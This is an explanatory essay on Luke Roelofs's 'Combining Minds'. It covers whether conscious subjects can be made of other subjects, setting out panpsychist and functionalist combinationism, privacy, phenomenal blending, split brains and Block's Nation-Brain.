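# Luke Roelofs's "Combining Minds": Can Conscious Subjects Be Made of Other Conscious Subjects?

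## What does "Combining Minds" claim, and why would anyone deny it?

In *Combining Minds: How to Think about Composite Subjectivity* (2019), the philosopher Luke Roelofs argues that one conscious mind can consist of others. Several conscious beings in the right relations could make up a further conscious being, whose experience would come entirely from theirs. Roelofs mostly writes of "subjects of experience" rather than minds. A subject is anything that has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be it. A person in pain is a subject, while a stone, on most views, is not.

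The question comes from a contrast between minds and bodies. Few people are puzzled that bodies have smaller bodies as parts. In the doctoral thesis *Combining Minds*, an earlier version of the book, Roelofs (2015) describes galaxies that contain nations, which contain people, who contain organs and cells, which contain molecules. Each level is nothing more than the things at the level below, suitably arranged. But if the cells, the people and the nations were all conscious, many philosophers would say that a person's mind was an extra mind, on top of the minds of the cells, and that the nation's was another again. The contrast also affects counting. In a post on the iCog blog, *split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness*, Roelofs points out that a skull holds one brain, eight or so lobes and billions of neurons, and that nobody has to choose among these answers. When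 people count minds, however, it seems that there must be one right number.

### The combination problem

Recent philosophers have argued about this contrast mostly in connection with panpsychism, the view that the basic constituents of matter are conscious. Panpsychists hope to explain human consciousness by treating a very simple form of consciousness as a basic ingredient of nature. Constitutive panpsychists add that human consciousness consists of the consciousness of the particles in a human being. The combination problem is the objection that this doesn't explain human consciousness, because many simple minds could not add up to one complex mind.

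The American psychologist and philosopher William James gave the classic statement of the objection in 1890. *Are Composite Subjects Possible?* (Siddharth 2024) quotes the passage at length. James imagined a hundred feelings packed as close together as possible. Each remains what it was, "shut in its own skin, windowless", and knows nothing of the others. If a consciousness of the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling and a "totally new fact". A special law of nature might produce it whenever the hundred came together, but it would not be identical to them, and nobody could deduce it from them. A panpsychist who concedes this has trouble explaining why particles need to be conscious, because a law that produces a human mind as a new fact could just as well produce it from unconscious matter.

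James did not think minds were special in this respect, though. In an early draft, *How to Combine Experiential Subjects*, Roelofs notes that James rejected real combination of every kind and held that what people call a combination is only an effect that several things have on something else. Roelofs tried there only to show that a subject made of subjects is no harder to understand than any other composite thing, and did not try to answer James's general doubt.

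In 2010, Roelofs came across the claim that "minds don't combine" and was puzzled that people were so sure of it. Roelofs recalls this in *Why Think About Composite Subjectivity?*, the first of four Brains Blog posts about the book from February 2019. Looking outside the debate on panpsychism, they found the same idea in discussions of group intentions, inner conflict and the structure of the brain. Philosophers in these discussions tended to assume it in passing, and when they gave reasons, Roelofs often found the reasons weak.

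"Combining Minds" gives several examples of writers resisting the idea that conscious subjects can be made of other conscious subjects. In an influential early formulation of functionalism (the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role), Hilary Putnam stipulated that nothing capable of pain divides into parts that each meet the definition of a pain-feeler. He wanted to keep swarms of bees from counting as single pain-feelers. Writers on social groups credit them with intentions, beliefs and even emotions, but not consciousness. Trenton Merricks and Peter Unger both considered that a human being minus one atom seems as fit to be conscious as the whole human being, which would mean that there are many overlapping persons wherever we would count one. They found this absurd, though neither is troubled by similar overlap among inanimate objects. Roelofs thinks the reactions differ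 because overlapping objects are plainly nothing in addition to one another, whereas people assume that overlapping minds would each be something extra.

Philosophers from Plotinus to Descartes to Franz Brentano also used the idea to argue against materialism. They reasoned that the mind is not material, because it has no parts and every material thing does. Brentano argued that if one thing in us did the seeing and another the hearing, we could no more compare a colour with a sound than two people could if one saw the colour and the other heard the sound. This is perhaps the most intuitive reason for denying that minds combine, and it assumes that parts of a mind would be as cut off from each other as two separate people are.

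### What combination is

Roelofs calls the widespread assumption anti-combination. On page 6 of the book they define it as the thesis that a conscious subject's experiential properties can never be mere combinations of those of other subjects which compose it. An experiential property is one defined by what it is like to have it. Combinationism is the opposing thesis, that a subject's experiential properties sometimes are such combinations. Everything then hangs on the word "combination", which Roelofs defines for tokens, that is, for particular instances of a property: the pain in someone's knee at noon, as opposed to pain in general. One token is a combination of others if and only if two conditions hold:

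- the others, together with the real relations among them, fully ground it;
- the others, together with the relations among them, fully explain it.

Grounding concerns how the world is put together. In the thesis, Roelofs illustrates it with the familiar image of God creating things. If the parts ground the whole, God needs only to create the parts in their relations for the whole to exist. Explanation concerns what someone could understand. A person who knew everything about the microphysics of a brain could in principle see why it has its large-scale physical features, but many philosophers believe that this person would still not see why it feels a certain way to be that brain. Roelofs asks whether the step from conscious parts to a conscious whole could be as transparent as the step from microphysical facts to large-scale physical ones. James had denied both grounding and explanation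 in the case of his hundred feelings. He held that the new feeling was something more than the old ones and that no one could deduce it from them.

Either condition might hold without the other. Someone might hold that the parts' experiences ground the whole's even though no amount of knowledge about the parts would reveal why. Roelofs regards such "brute grounding" as too easy, because it asserts the disputed connection without making sense of it. Conversely, if wholes are more fundamental than their parts, as some philosophers think, facts about the parts might explain the whole without grounding it. In *Putting our minds together*, a talk on the book, O Conaill (2020) points out a further difficulty. Roelofs is sympathetic to the idea that an aggregate simply is its parts taken together, and allows that a thing can sometimes be identical with what grounds it. But on the usual view nothing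 explains itself, so if the parts ground the whole by being identical with it, it may be doubtful that they also explain it. One way out that O Conaill mentions is to say that explanations connect descriptions of things, not the things themselves.

Combinationism is also stronger than two similar claims. In the thesis, Roelofs distinguishes three claims: that a subject can have parts, that those parts can themselves be subjects, and that the parts' experiences can fully explain the experience of the whole. Descartes would reject all three. A materialist who follows Putnam accepts the first but denies that any part of a conscious animal is conscious in the same way as the animal. An emergentist panpsychist may well accept the first two, holding that a conscious human contains conscious particles, but still think that the human's consciousness is something new that the particles' experiences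 do not explain. Only the combinationist accepts the third. Saying that a person's total experience contains a visual experience as a part does not amount to combinationism either, because nobody supposes that a second subject has only the visual experience.

These are all claims about what is possible. A combinationist need not think that every whole with conscious parts is conscious in any rich sense. Roelofs gives the example of the solar system, which contains conscious brains but is not itself conscious in any everyday sense, at the start of *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, the second of the four Brains Blog posts.

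### The argument from privacy

In chapter 2 of *Combining Minds*, Roelofs answers five arguments for anti-combination, by the count of Schwitzgebel's (2021) review. The most direct is the argument from privacy, which holds that no token experience belongs to more than one subject. Two people may have exactly similar experiences of red, and in a loose sense this is "the same" experience. Schwitzgebel compares them to two people who take the same car to work in the sense that each drives a 2009 Honda Accord. Privacy allows this but rules out sharing a token experience, which would be like carpooling. A whole is not identical with any of its parts, so if a person's parts are subjects, they can't share any experiences with the person. The person's consciousness is then something separate, like James's hundred-and-first feeling, and it is hard to see how the parts' experiences could ground or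 explain it.

Roelofs keeps the principle that experiences are private but narrows its scope. In *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, Roelofs (2016) distinguishes between distinct and discrete subjects. Two subjects are distinct if they are not identical. They are discrete if they also have no part in common and neither is part of the other. A person and that person's brain would be distinct but not discrete, while two strangers on a bus are both. When people say that nobody else can have my experience, they are thinking of discrete subjects. So Roelofs proposes that no token experience can belong to two discrete subjects, which leaves open that a person shares experiences with their own parts, or with a larger system that contains them.

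One reason to resist this is that it seems natural to count property instances by the property, the time and the thing that has it. By that rule, two subjects could never share a single experience. Roelofs replies that the rule already fails for ordinary parts and wholes. A scratch on a car's roof is also a scratch on the car, but there is only one scratch. A man metabolises alcohol when his liver does, and conjoined twins with a single liver both do so through one process. If someone's head, torso and four limbs weigh ten kilograms each, the scale shows sixty kilograms, not a hundred and twenty. Philip Goff, William Seager and Sean Allen-Hermanson make the same point about a forty-pound office chair in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem*.

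These examples are good evidence that a part and a whole can share one instance of a property, but they do not show that experience can be shared this way. A car has a scratch if its roof has one, but it is not made of glass just because its windscreen is. Roelofs therefore needs a separate defence of what he calls Experience Inheritance, the stronger principle that an aggregate has every experience its parts have.

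Another reason to resist is that privacy seems to distinguish the mental from the physical. Anyone can in principle know a physical fact equally well, but only the person in pain knows that pain directly. Roelofs thinks the narrower principle preserves this difference, since it still limits direct knowledge of an experience to those involved in its occurrence. This limited point seems right, although Siddharth objects that it sets the original intuition aside without refuting it.

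### Unity between subjects

Sharing alone would not give a whole the kind of consciousness that people have. Someone who hears traffic while looking at a screen has both experiences together, and there is something it is like to have them together. Philosophers call this phenomenal unity, and have studied it as a relation within a single subject. If it can hold only within one subject, Brentano's comparison is right, because nothing unifies the seeing part's experiences with the hearing part's, and the parts cannot account for the unity of the whole. Roelofs therefore holds that the same relation can connect the experiences of different subjects.

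In the 2016 paper Roelofs sets out an argument that this is impossible. Suppose subject A has a sound experience, a different subject B has a colour experience, and the two experiences are unified. Then there is something it is like to have both, so there is a larger experience that includes them. An experience needs a subject, so some subject C has the larger experience, and therefore has the sound and colour experiences too. If no two subjects can share an experience, C must be identical to both A and B. But then A and B are the same subject, which contradicts the assumption that they are different.

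The restricted form of privacy removes the contradiction, because C can have A and B as parts and share the sound with one and the colour with the other. It also implies that experiences of A and B can be unified only if both belong to some larger subject, though A and B need not overlap each other. Roelofs says that if engineers used radio implants to unify some of two people's experiences, the two could remain discrete, but the pair (or some larger group that includes them) would have to be a conscious subject too.

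Another worry is how the sound would feel to A. Experiences that occur together often alter one another, so one might think that A, who does not have the colour, must hear the sound as it would be in isolation. Roelofs answers that the sound's character depends on what it is unified with, and it is unified with the colour whether or not A has the colour. It is hard to imagine what this would be like for A, but Roelofs suggests comparing it to ordinary perception, in which we are aware of the far side of a house as present although we do not see it.

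### Why there are several theories

According to Leidenhag's (2022) review, *Combining Minds* has four parts of two chapters each, followed by a short concluding chapter. Roelofs introduces the terms and arguments in the first part, then develops combinationism for panpsychists (chapters 3 and 4), for functionalists (5 and 6) and for persons, with their self-consciousness and agency (7 and 8).

Roelofs had not planned to write several theories, but found that an argument with force against combining one sort of "mind" had none against another, because people meant different things by the same words. As Leidenhag explains, a "subject" may be the thing that supports consciousness, such as a brain or a soul, or it may be a persona, a self with a certain character and identity over time. A "whole" may be an aggregate like a pile of sand, which is still sand when divided, or a structured thing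 like a car, which stops being a car when cut in half. "Unity" is the most ambiguous term. Besides phenomenal unity, Roelofs distinguishes consistency among a subject's states, causal dependence among them, joint access to them, and the representation of features as belonging together, as when redness and squareness appear as one red square. Some philosophers take phenomenal unity to be basic and all-or-nothing, while others think it results from the other kinds and comes in degrees.

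Roelofs speaks of three theories, one for each of the book's later divisions. Panpsychist combinationism treats subjects as supporters of experience, wholes as aggregates, and unity as basic. Functionalist combinationism requires structured wholes and has two versions, one for functionalists who are also panpsychists and treat phenomenal unity as basic, and one for those who reduce it to the other kinds of unity. Leidenhag counts these versions separately, which makes four theories. Psychological combinationism concerns persons and takes subjects to be personas. A reader can accept one theory and reject the rest, but Roelofs believes all of them, on the ground that each conception of the mind picks out something real.

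The book does not depend on that belief. Roelofs's stated aim is to weaken the case for anti-combination by describing several "consistent, plausible ways that minds might combine" (p. 296), and Schwitzgebel calls the approach "programmatic and defensive". Anti-combination is a claim about what can never happen, so one coherent account of how it could happen would defeat it, even if no actual mind worked that way.

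## How could the experiences of particles make up a human mind?

Roelofs develops the theory for panpsychists in chapters 3 and 4 of *Combining Minds*. It begins with microsubjects, which are the fundamental physical things considered as subjects of experience. Roelofs's usual example is the electron, but physicists have to settle which things are fundamental. If these turn out to be fields or strings, panpsychists should hold that those are conscious, as Roelofs and Buchanan (2018) explain in *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being*.

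### What an electron might feel

Nobody knows what it is like to be an electron, if it is like anything. Roelofs tries only to show that there is room for an answer between a "ceiling" and a "floor" (p. 77). The ceiling is the most complexity that anyone could sensibly attribute to an electron's experience, and the floor is the least that would still help to explain ours. As Leidenhag describes it, Roelofs guesses that the electron feels a bare "something" against a background of "something else", and that the way a force feels motivates the electron to move blindly towards or away from the source of the force (p. 78).

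Roelofs's panpsychism is "Russellian", after the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Physicists describe a property such as charge by what it does, such as how charged things attract and repel one another, which leaves open what charge is in itself. Russellian panpsychists propose that it is a kind of experience. This adds no mental force to the ones in physics, so an electron still moves exactly as physicists predict.

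In the fourth Brains Blog post, Roelofs answers a sceptic by saying that panpsychists unanimously deny that electrons have perceptions, emotions, imagination or memories. Such abilities need a complicated causal organisation, which an electron lacks. Panpsychists also have no reason to attribute them to electrons, because science can in principle explain how a complex system remembers or plans. They think science cannot explain phenomenal consciousness, the fact that any of this feels like something, and they treat only that as basic. An electron's consciousness would lack attention and reflection, which Roelofs admits is very hard to imagine, because whatever we imagine is already mixed up with our own attention and reflection.

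### Three principles of combination

Three principles connect these simple experiences with the experiences of larger things. Siddharth gives their exact wording, which comes to this:

- Experience Inheritance (p. 79): if any part of an aggregate has an experience, the aggregate has that same experience.
- The Micro-Unity Hypothesis (p. 80): at least one of the fundamental physical relations is, in its inner nature, phenomenal unity. When two microsubjects stand in that relation, their experiences join to form a composite experience.
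- The Substantive Indiscernibility of Parts and Aggregate (p. 84): for every property of a part, the aggregate has a corresponding property, and for every property of the aggregate, one or more parts have a corresponding property, singly or together.

The last principle is the most general, and Roelofs uses it to support the first. Siddharth connects it with the view that a whole is just its parts taken together. The philosopher David Lewis illustrated this view by saying that anyone who listed all the cats, and then the thing they make up, would be counting the same cats twice. If a person is many particles taken together, then an experience in one of the particles is already an experience in the person. Roelofs concludes that Experience Inheritance is true a priori (pp. 107–8) and so needs no extra law of nature. This argument provides the separate defence that examples like the scratched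 car could not, although critics dispute it. A car with a glass windscreen has a corresponding property, being partly glass, but Roelofs needs a closer correspondence for experience.

A simpler way to picture the theory is to compare consciousness to weight. In Schwitzgebel's version of the comparison, a person weighs 70 kilograms, their brain 1.5 kilograms, and an electron in the brain about 9 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms. Nobody adds these weights together, because the person's weight already includes the other two. Similarly, Roelofs thinks that a person, their brain and an electron in it can all be conscious without there being three separate lots of consciousness. The comparison is imperfect because a 70-kilogram body does not itself weigh 1.5 kilograms, whereas by Experience Inheritance a person has the very experience that the electron has.

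Suppose there are only three microsubjects, A, B and C, whose only experiences are a, b and c respectively. If a single particle counts as an aggregate of one, they form seven aggregates, and each is a subject.

| Subject | Basic experiences | Composite experience once A and B are unified |
|---|---|---|
| A | a | none |
| B | b | none |
| C | c | none |
| A+B | a, b | a together with b |
| A+C | a, c | none |
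| B+C | b, c | none |
| A+B+C | a, b, c | a together with b |

The twelve entries in the middle column list only three basic token experiences, some of them repeatedly. Experience a, for instance, occurs once but has four subjects. Roelofs's restricted version of privacy allows this because all four contain A. With ten microsubjects there would be 1,023 aggregates but still only ten basic experiences.

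Before A and B are unified, the pair A+B has a and has b, but there is nothing it is like for it to have both together. It is a subject only in a very thin sense. According to the Micro-Unity Hypothesis, when A and B come to stand in the right physical relation, A+B has a composite experience of a together with b. A+B+C inherits this experience, though c remains separate from it. This adds no new subject and no fourth basic experience. If Roelofs is right, the composite experience consists of a, b and the relation between them, so it is unlike James's hundred-and-first feeling.

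Roelofs does not commit to one physical relation that unifies experiences. If every kind of physical interaction unifies them, then unity is nearly everywhere. Leidenhag describes the result as an ocean of consciousness with no clear way to divide one subject from another. Phenomenal unity would then be as common in a table as in a brain, and something else would have to explain the difference between them.

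### Why tables and solar systems would be conscious

Experience Inheritance has no exceptions, so it implies that a table, all the air in a room, a person together with that air, and the solar system are conscious subjects. Roelofs accepts this and argues that panpsychists have no satisfactory way to avoid it.

The argument starts with a brain and a table leg, which contain the same sort of matter in different arrangements. Between any two arrangements there is an intermediate one, so the brain could in principle be turned into the table leg by tiny steps. Suppose that the brain inherits consciousness from its particles and the table leg does not. Then the boundary between them is either sharp or vague. If it is sharp, one tiny step separates a conscious whole from an unconscious one, and it seems arbitrary that the boundary falls at that step rather than the next. Roelofs and Buchanan add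 that the systems on either side of the boundary would behave almost identically, so the whole's consciousness would seem to have no effect on its behavior.

A vague boundary is the natural answer for most properties, but panpsychists can't explain one for consciousness in the usual way. "Bald" is vague because many precise cut-offs, each a number of hairs, would fit the word about equally well. Panpsychists hold that consciousness is fundamental, so they have nothing more basic, like the hairs, to use in stating the competing cut-offs. Roelofs concludes that there is no boundary at all. Lewis argued similarly that any things whatever make up a whole, even the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey, which form a "trout-turkey".

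Roelofs and Buchanan call panpsychists who accept this conclusion "universalist" and those who reject it "restrictive", and disagree with each other about whether restriction is worth its drawbacks. Hedda Hassel Mørch, a restrictive panpsychist, attributes consciousness to fundamental things and to "properly unified" complex things such as humans and animals, under a principle that nobody has yet found. Itay Shani's test is whether something is a cohesive system that maintains its characteristic organisation through a balance of opposing forces. Roelofs and Buchanan object that cohesion comes in degrees, and that even a heap of sand has some. Being alive would be a clearer test, but it would count bacteria and sea sponges as conscious and rule out every possible machine. Integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's mathematical account of consciousness, is more precise,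 but it implies that a large enough grid of logic gates is more conscious than a human.

A restrictive panpsychist could also accept a sharp line as a brute law of nature, much as physicists accept constants whose values they can't explain. The vagueness argument does not rule this out. But human consciousness would then depend on the extra law as well as on the particles and their relations, so it would be hard to maintain that it was nothing more than the particles' consciousness. The argument therefore seems strong, at least for constitutive panpsychists.

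Roelofs thinks the real task is to become comfortable with universalism, and gives several reasons why it is less extravagant than it sounds. First, the additional subjects add no consciousness to the world. A trout-turkey has no gills or wings beyond those of the trout and the turkey, and its consciousness would be nothing beyond theirs. Universalism also treats consciousness like other fundamental properties, since everything composed of particles with mass has mass. And as Schwitzgebel points out, it avoids the puzzle of when two minds joined bit by bit suddenly become one subject. On this view, the pair was a subject all along, and only its degree of integration changes.

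Roelofs thinks that people who ask whether fish or plants are conscious usually want to know whether they have an interesting kind of consciousness. The panpsychist can easily say that they are conscious, but this does not answer that question. To address it, Roelofs uses a further principle, Conditional Experience Inheritance, which says that a whole shares a part's experience, with the same functional role, only if the part is suitably connected to the rest.

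The same distinction helps explain why it seems obvious that tables are not conscious. Roelofs and Buchanan argue that we recognise consciousness in other things by recognising particular states that we know from our own case, such as pain or attention. If something had only experiences utterly unlike ours, we would not notice them, so it would seem unconscious to us. The impression that something is not conscious is therefore poor evidence, though the impression that something is conscious is good evidence. This means that universalism can't be refuted just by pointing out that tables seem unconscious, but it gives no positive reason to believe universalism. Universalism also wouldn't imply that eating a carrot is as bad as eating a pig, because on most theories, what matters morally is whether a being has particular states such as suffering or desire.

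### A few basic qualities and the many we know

Nothing so far explains why human experience has the qualities it has. Physicists describe only a few kinds of fundamental property, so if the experiences of particles match these properties, there should be few basic qualities of experience. The palette problem is to explain how so few could produce the colours, sounds, smells, pains and moods that people experience. Roelofs (2014), in *Phenomenal Blending and the Palette Problem*, quotes the philosopher Michael Lockwood's version, in which a neuron in the auditory cortex has no special quality that sets it apart from one in the visual cortex, yet a sound is nothing like a flash. Lockwood compared the problem to painting a Turner sunset with only black and white paint.

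One solution is a large palette, on which every quality that humans experience already occurs among the particles. Roelofs dislikes this because it requires hundreds of fundamental qualities, far more than the fundamental physical properties they would need to match. Roelofs prefers a small palette, whose few qualities blend to produce the rest. In a phenomenal blend, a subject has one quality simply by having two or more others in the right relation. The original qualities remain present in the blend, and someone who fully understood them and their relation could see why they produce it.

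Roelofs introduces the idea with colours. A person who sees a red patch beside a yellow one experiences red and yellow together, but also as distinct. They can attend to the red alone, judge how sharply the two contrast, and remember each well enough to recognise it later. Roelofs claims that someone could experience red and yellow together without experiencing them as distinct, and so be unable to do any of these things. Roelofs cautiously suggests that this sometimes happens when people see orange.

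Under the fourth blog post, a commenter named Michael doubted that blending could explain how particles' experiences make up a human mind. He wrote that whatever an electron feels, it is surely different in quality from pain or from listening to Beethoven. If a new quality has to appear somewhere, he argued, panpsychists might as well let consciousness emerge from unconscious matter. Roelofs replied with the example of two unfamiliar smells that a person takes for a single smell. Michael found the example ambiguous, because two odours in the air may together cause one new experience without that experience consisting of two others. Roelofs agreed that blending stimuli differs from blending experiences, and that only blending experiences matters for the theory, but said that this distinction gives no reason to think experiences never blend.

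James had made a similar objection about lemonade. The drink contains lemon and sugar, he said, but its taste does not contain their tastes, which are "absent utterly". Roelofs answers that "tasting lemon-sourness" can mean tasting only sourness or tasting it along with something else. Someone drinking lemonade does not do the first but may do the second. Similarly, a litre of water can fill a half-litre jug with some left over. If the sweetness slightly alters the sourness, the blend may still contain a close counterpart of the sourness of pure lemon.

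This reply shows that James had not proved blending impossible, but as Roelofs concedes, it does not show that orange or lemonade is a blend. The brain processes that usually produce sourness and sweetness might, when they occur together, produce a third, simple taste. The small palette also requires "seamless" blends, whose ingredients nobody can pick out, and the most convincing examples are not seamless. A trained listener can pick out the notes in a guitar chord that once sounded simple. Pain may be a closer case, since its sensory and unpleasant components are hard to imagine apart, but some patients have one without the other.

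But no familiar set of qualities looks like a suitable palette. Colin McGinn objected that nobody could get pains from experiences of colour, or emotions from thoughts. Roelofs agrees, and proposes that the basic qualities are ones we cannot imagine. When people can't imagine a quality, it is usually because they have never experienced it, as with a bat's sonar. With the basic qualities, they would have the experience but never be able to separate it from others. Roelofs compares this to someone with a fear of spiders who tries to imagine how a friend finds a tarantula adorable. They can picture the spider and know what it is to find something adorable, but they can't picture the spider without the fear.

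Roelofs also suggests that qualities may blend by default, whenever experiences are unified and the subject has no means of telling them apart. We would then need to explain how someone can see red beside yellow rather than a blend of the two, which takes a visual system that assigns the colours to different places. This would also help to explain how a table could have unified experiences but nothing like a human mind.

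### Why introspection does not reveal the particles

Experience Inheritance implies that a person has every experience that any particle in their body has. But someone listening to a steady, pure tone does not notice billions of tiny experiences. Roelofs explains this in the thesis with an idea from Leibniz and Spinoza. Leibniz compared our perceptions to the murmur of the sea, in which we hear innumerable waves together but cannot attend to each one.

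Roelofs calls two experiences "confused", for a given subject and a given mental act, if the subject can perform the act on both at once but not on either separately. The confusion is radical if the subject cannot single out either experience by any mental act, even with training or better conditions. Roelofs thinks the experiences of particles are radically confused, unlike the din of a crowded bar, in which a person can usually follow one voice with a little time and effort. The brain cannot register each of the trillions of events in its neurons, because the effect of any one on the rest is too weak to stand out from the noise. To track them all, it would need something like a trillion electron microscopes pointed at one another's parts.

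A person could not discover radical confusion by introspection, because noticing that there were several experiences would already require some way of telling them apart. Roelofs therefore can't point to a clear example. They argue that radical confusion is possible because milder cases each have some of its features, and nothing seems to prevent those features from occurring together. This is a reasonable defence, but only someone with other grounds for panpsychism has much reason to think that our experience is actually radically confused.

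Panpsychists also have to be careful about how much error they attribute to introspection. Their case against physicalism depends on the claim that having an experience reveals something of its nature, as Roelofs (2020) explains in *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion*. If introspection could be thoroughly wrong, a physicalist could reply that consciousness merely seems to be more than brain activity. But people should be able to tell that their experiences consist of smaller ones if introspection reveals everything about them. Philip Goff relies on this full revelation when he argues against the small palette by saying that red and minty experiences have nothing in common. Roelofs defends a middle position, that introspection reveals enough to refute physicalism but can leave shared ingredients unnoticed.

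## Can brain parts, groups and personalities be subjects within a larger subject?

People who reject panpsychism also have to address how conscious subjects combine. Most materialists would call both a human brain and the human being who contains it conscious. Roelofs offers functionalists an account of how the two are related, and a separate account of personalities, which combine differently.

### Why a person shares their brain's experiences

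Roelofs and the solar system both contain Roelofs's brain, but only Roelofs is conscious in the everyday sense. According to the second Brains Blog post, this is because the brain controls what Roelofs does and responds to what happens to them, so a brain state plays roughly the same role in the whole person as it does in the brain. The same state has almost no effect on how the solar system behaves.

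Roelofs's general rule is Conditional Experience Inheritance (p. 183). If a part of X has an experience that plays a certain functional role, then X has the same experience, in the same or a similar role, to the extent that the experience is sensitive to, controls and coordinates with other events in X. A whole can therefore share a part's experience to a greater or lesser degree. Roelofs thinks this is compatible with the panpsychist's unconditional principle, which concerns only bare feeling and not its role in perception or planning.

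The conditional principle is an unfinished analysis. Functionalists have had trouble saying exactly what it is to play a functional role, and Roelofs admits being unable to help much with that. In a comment under the post, Roelofs calls control, sensitivity and coordination "very much a placeholder".

In the thesis, Roelofs supports an earlier version of the principle with what they call the easy case, in which a highly integrated whole has exactly one conscious part. That part guides the whole's behaviour and perceives what happens in the other parts. It is natural to think the whole has that part's experiences and no others. A materialist can apply this to a body and its brain, and a dualist to a body and its soul.

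Even Philip Goff accepted a version of the easy case, although he had argued that the existence of some subjects never guarantees the existence of another. He considered a physical duplicate of a human that has no human experience, although one microscopic part of it has the full range. Goff thought this description incoherent, because giving the part those experiences already gives them to the whole. According to Roelofs, Goff could reconcile his two views by saying that the whole has experiences only derivatively, as a demographer might count the children of Christians as Christians whatever they believe. But if that means the whole doesn't literally have the experiences, it no longer explains why the description is incoherent. The easy case gives good reason to think that a whole can share the experiences of one part, but it doesn't settle what happens when several parts are conscious.

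### One brain in the head and another in the foot

Roelofs next imagines a human body with two separate brains, one in the head and one in the foot. If only one brain controls the body and senses what happens to it, the whole has that brain's experiences. This is the easy case again, which Roelofs calls "trivial combination" because everything in the whole's mind comes from one part.

Now suppose the brains work together and both control the whole body. Each meets the condition for passing its experiences on to the whole, so the whole has both sets. If the head brain sees a ball and the foot brain feels the grass, the whole sees the ball and feels the grass. There are now three subjects, and no two have the same experiences.

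This does not yet give the whole a mind like ours, because nothing so far implies that it has the sight and the feeling together. Roelofs makes the same point in a reply to a reader, using the example of two ordinary people who could learn to operate one robot very smoothly. Their experiences would be no more unified than those of people in many everyday social interactions. Conditional Experience Inheritance concerns which subjects have an experience, and unifying one experience with another requires a further relation.

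Roelofs sometimes calls this further relation "phenomenal binding", but says that the phrase is "just a label marking my ignorance". They suggest that the relation has a physical aspect, an aspect within a single subject's experience, and an aspect between subjects. The best candidate for the physical aspect may be the integration of information, in a sense that draws on Tononi's theory without accepting all of it, though Roelofs calls this a placeholder too. So the functionalist theory includes an account of when a whole shares its parts' experiences, but only a sketch of how those experiences become one stream.

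### Does this mean there are too many minds?

If a person and their brain are both conscious, there seem to be two minds instead of one, and it is hard to stop at two. Roelofs points out that a person's top half, or all of them except the left foot, would probably stay conscious if the rest were removed and a suitable life-support system took over. The rest of the body does not seem to suppress consciousness in these parts now, so it is hard to see why they would lack it. There are also trillions of near-duplicates, such as Merricks and Unger's human being minus one atom. Philosophers call this the problem of too many minds.

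Roelofs follows the philosopher C. S. Sutton in saying that the person and the brain are conscious in a "non-summative" way. They are two subjects, but they share one stream of consciousness, and neither adds to the other's consciousness. That is why it sounds wrong to say that there are two conscious subjects.

Roelofs also gives an account of how we count, adapted from David Lewis. On this account, when someone says there is one chair in a room, they mean that all the objects there that fit the word "chair" overlap almost completely. More than one object fits the word, since the chair minus a splinter would fit it too. We could count people the same way, and would then get the usual answer of one.

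In *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* (2024), Roelofs considers metaphysical, phenomenological and moral arguments for treating overlapping minds as more problematic than overlapping objects, and argues that all of them fail. They conclude that a theory that implies many overlapping minds may still be false, but that nobody can reject it merely because it implies them. If the argument works, it could help many materialists, since Segal contends in *Materialism and Mental Manyism* that materialism implies millions of conscious subjects wherever we thought there was one.

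One difficulty remains even if the extra subjects add no consciousness. Merricks objected that if so many overlapping things are thinking my thoughts, I can't tell which of them I am. In the thesis, Roelofs largely accepts this. They propose that "I" can refer both to the subject using it and to the largest or most integrated subject that shares in using it, so little depends on telling them apart. But Roelofs also calls the uncertainty "troubling", and it seems harder to accept than the extra subjects themselves.

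### Hemispheres and split brains

Our own situation may be similar to that of the body with two brains. A person can lose one cerebral hemisphere and remain lucid and conscious, so each hemisphere seems able to support consciousness without the other. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, uses such patients to argue that an ordinary brain hosts many minds at once, if minds depend only on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains. A functionalist could reject that condition and reply that a hemisphere's role changes when the other is gone, and that it becomes conscious in its own right only then.

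Roelofs is willing to accept that each hemisphere is conscious, but does not rely on this claim. The hemispheres differ from the head and foot case mainly because nerve fibres connect them closely enough to unify their experiences. On the functionalist theory, each hemisphere can still be a subject. Each could have some of the brain's experiences and lack others, even though all of them are unified.

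Surgeons have cut the largest bundle of these fibres, the corpus callosum, in some patients to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. These patients behave normally most of the time. But the iCog post describes an experiment in which researchers flash the word "keyring" so that "key" reaches only the right hemisphere and "ring" only the left. The patient picks out a key with the left hand and a ring with the right. When asked what they saw, they report only "ring", because the left hemisphere controls speech.

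Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits these patients. If we say they have two, he saw no reason not to say that everyone has two, which normally run in parallel so well that nobody notices. He also saw no reason to stop at two, since surgery could separate vision from speech within one hemisphere. He concluded that our concept of a person fails in these cases.

Roelofs accepts the conclusion that Nagel wanted to avoid. They think that both hemispheres are conscious, that smaller parts of them are too, and that the whole brain is conscious because of its parts and the relations among them. In the experiments, the whole is less unified than usual. Roelofs thinks that once we know which connections are missing, it isn't important whether we count one mind or two, just as most people would think it isn't important whether we count one brain or two.

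Other philosophers do choose a number of subjects. Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018), argues that each split-brain human being contains two minds, two subjects of experience and two intentional agents. Tim Bayne and David Chalmers have suggested a single subject whose experiences are all felt together, but fall into two groups that cannot exchange information. Roelofs can agree with Schechter that the hemispheres are subjects while holding that the whole is a subject too. The relaxed attitude doesn't settle whether there is anything it is like to have the "key" and "ring" experiences together, which is where Schechter disagrees with Bayne and Chalmers. The answer depends on phenomenal binding, the part of the theory that Roelofs has not worked out.

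### Nations and the nesting problem

Conditional Experience Inheritance also applies to things larger than a person. In 1978, Ned Block imagined a nation whose people use walkie-talkies to simulate a human brain, each doing a small part of the work. Many readers find it absurd that the nation as a whole would be conscious, and Block used this reaction to argue against functionalism. Roelofs argues in chapter 6 that this "Nation-Brain" would be conscious, and explains that this seems so strange partly because we are very reluctant to attribute a mind to anything obviously made of parts, especially when the parts are people.

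Roelofs doesn't think the right outward behaviour is enough, though. A reader asked about John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Roelofs replied that a system could understand something that the man inside it doesn't. But they added that everything in the room passes through one slow bottleneck, so its internal structure is quite unlike a brain's, and it may have no mind of a familiar kind. They have the same doubt about some versions of the Nation-Brain.

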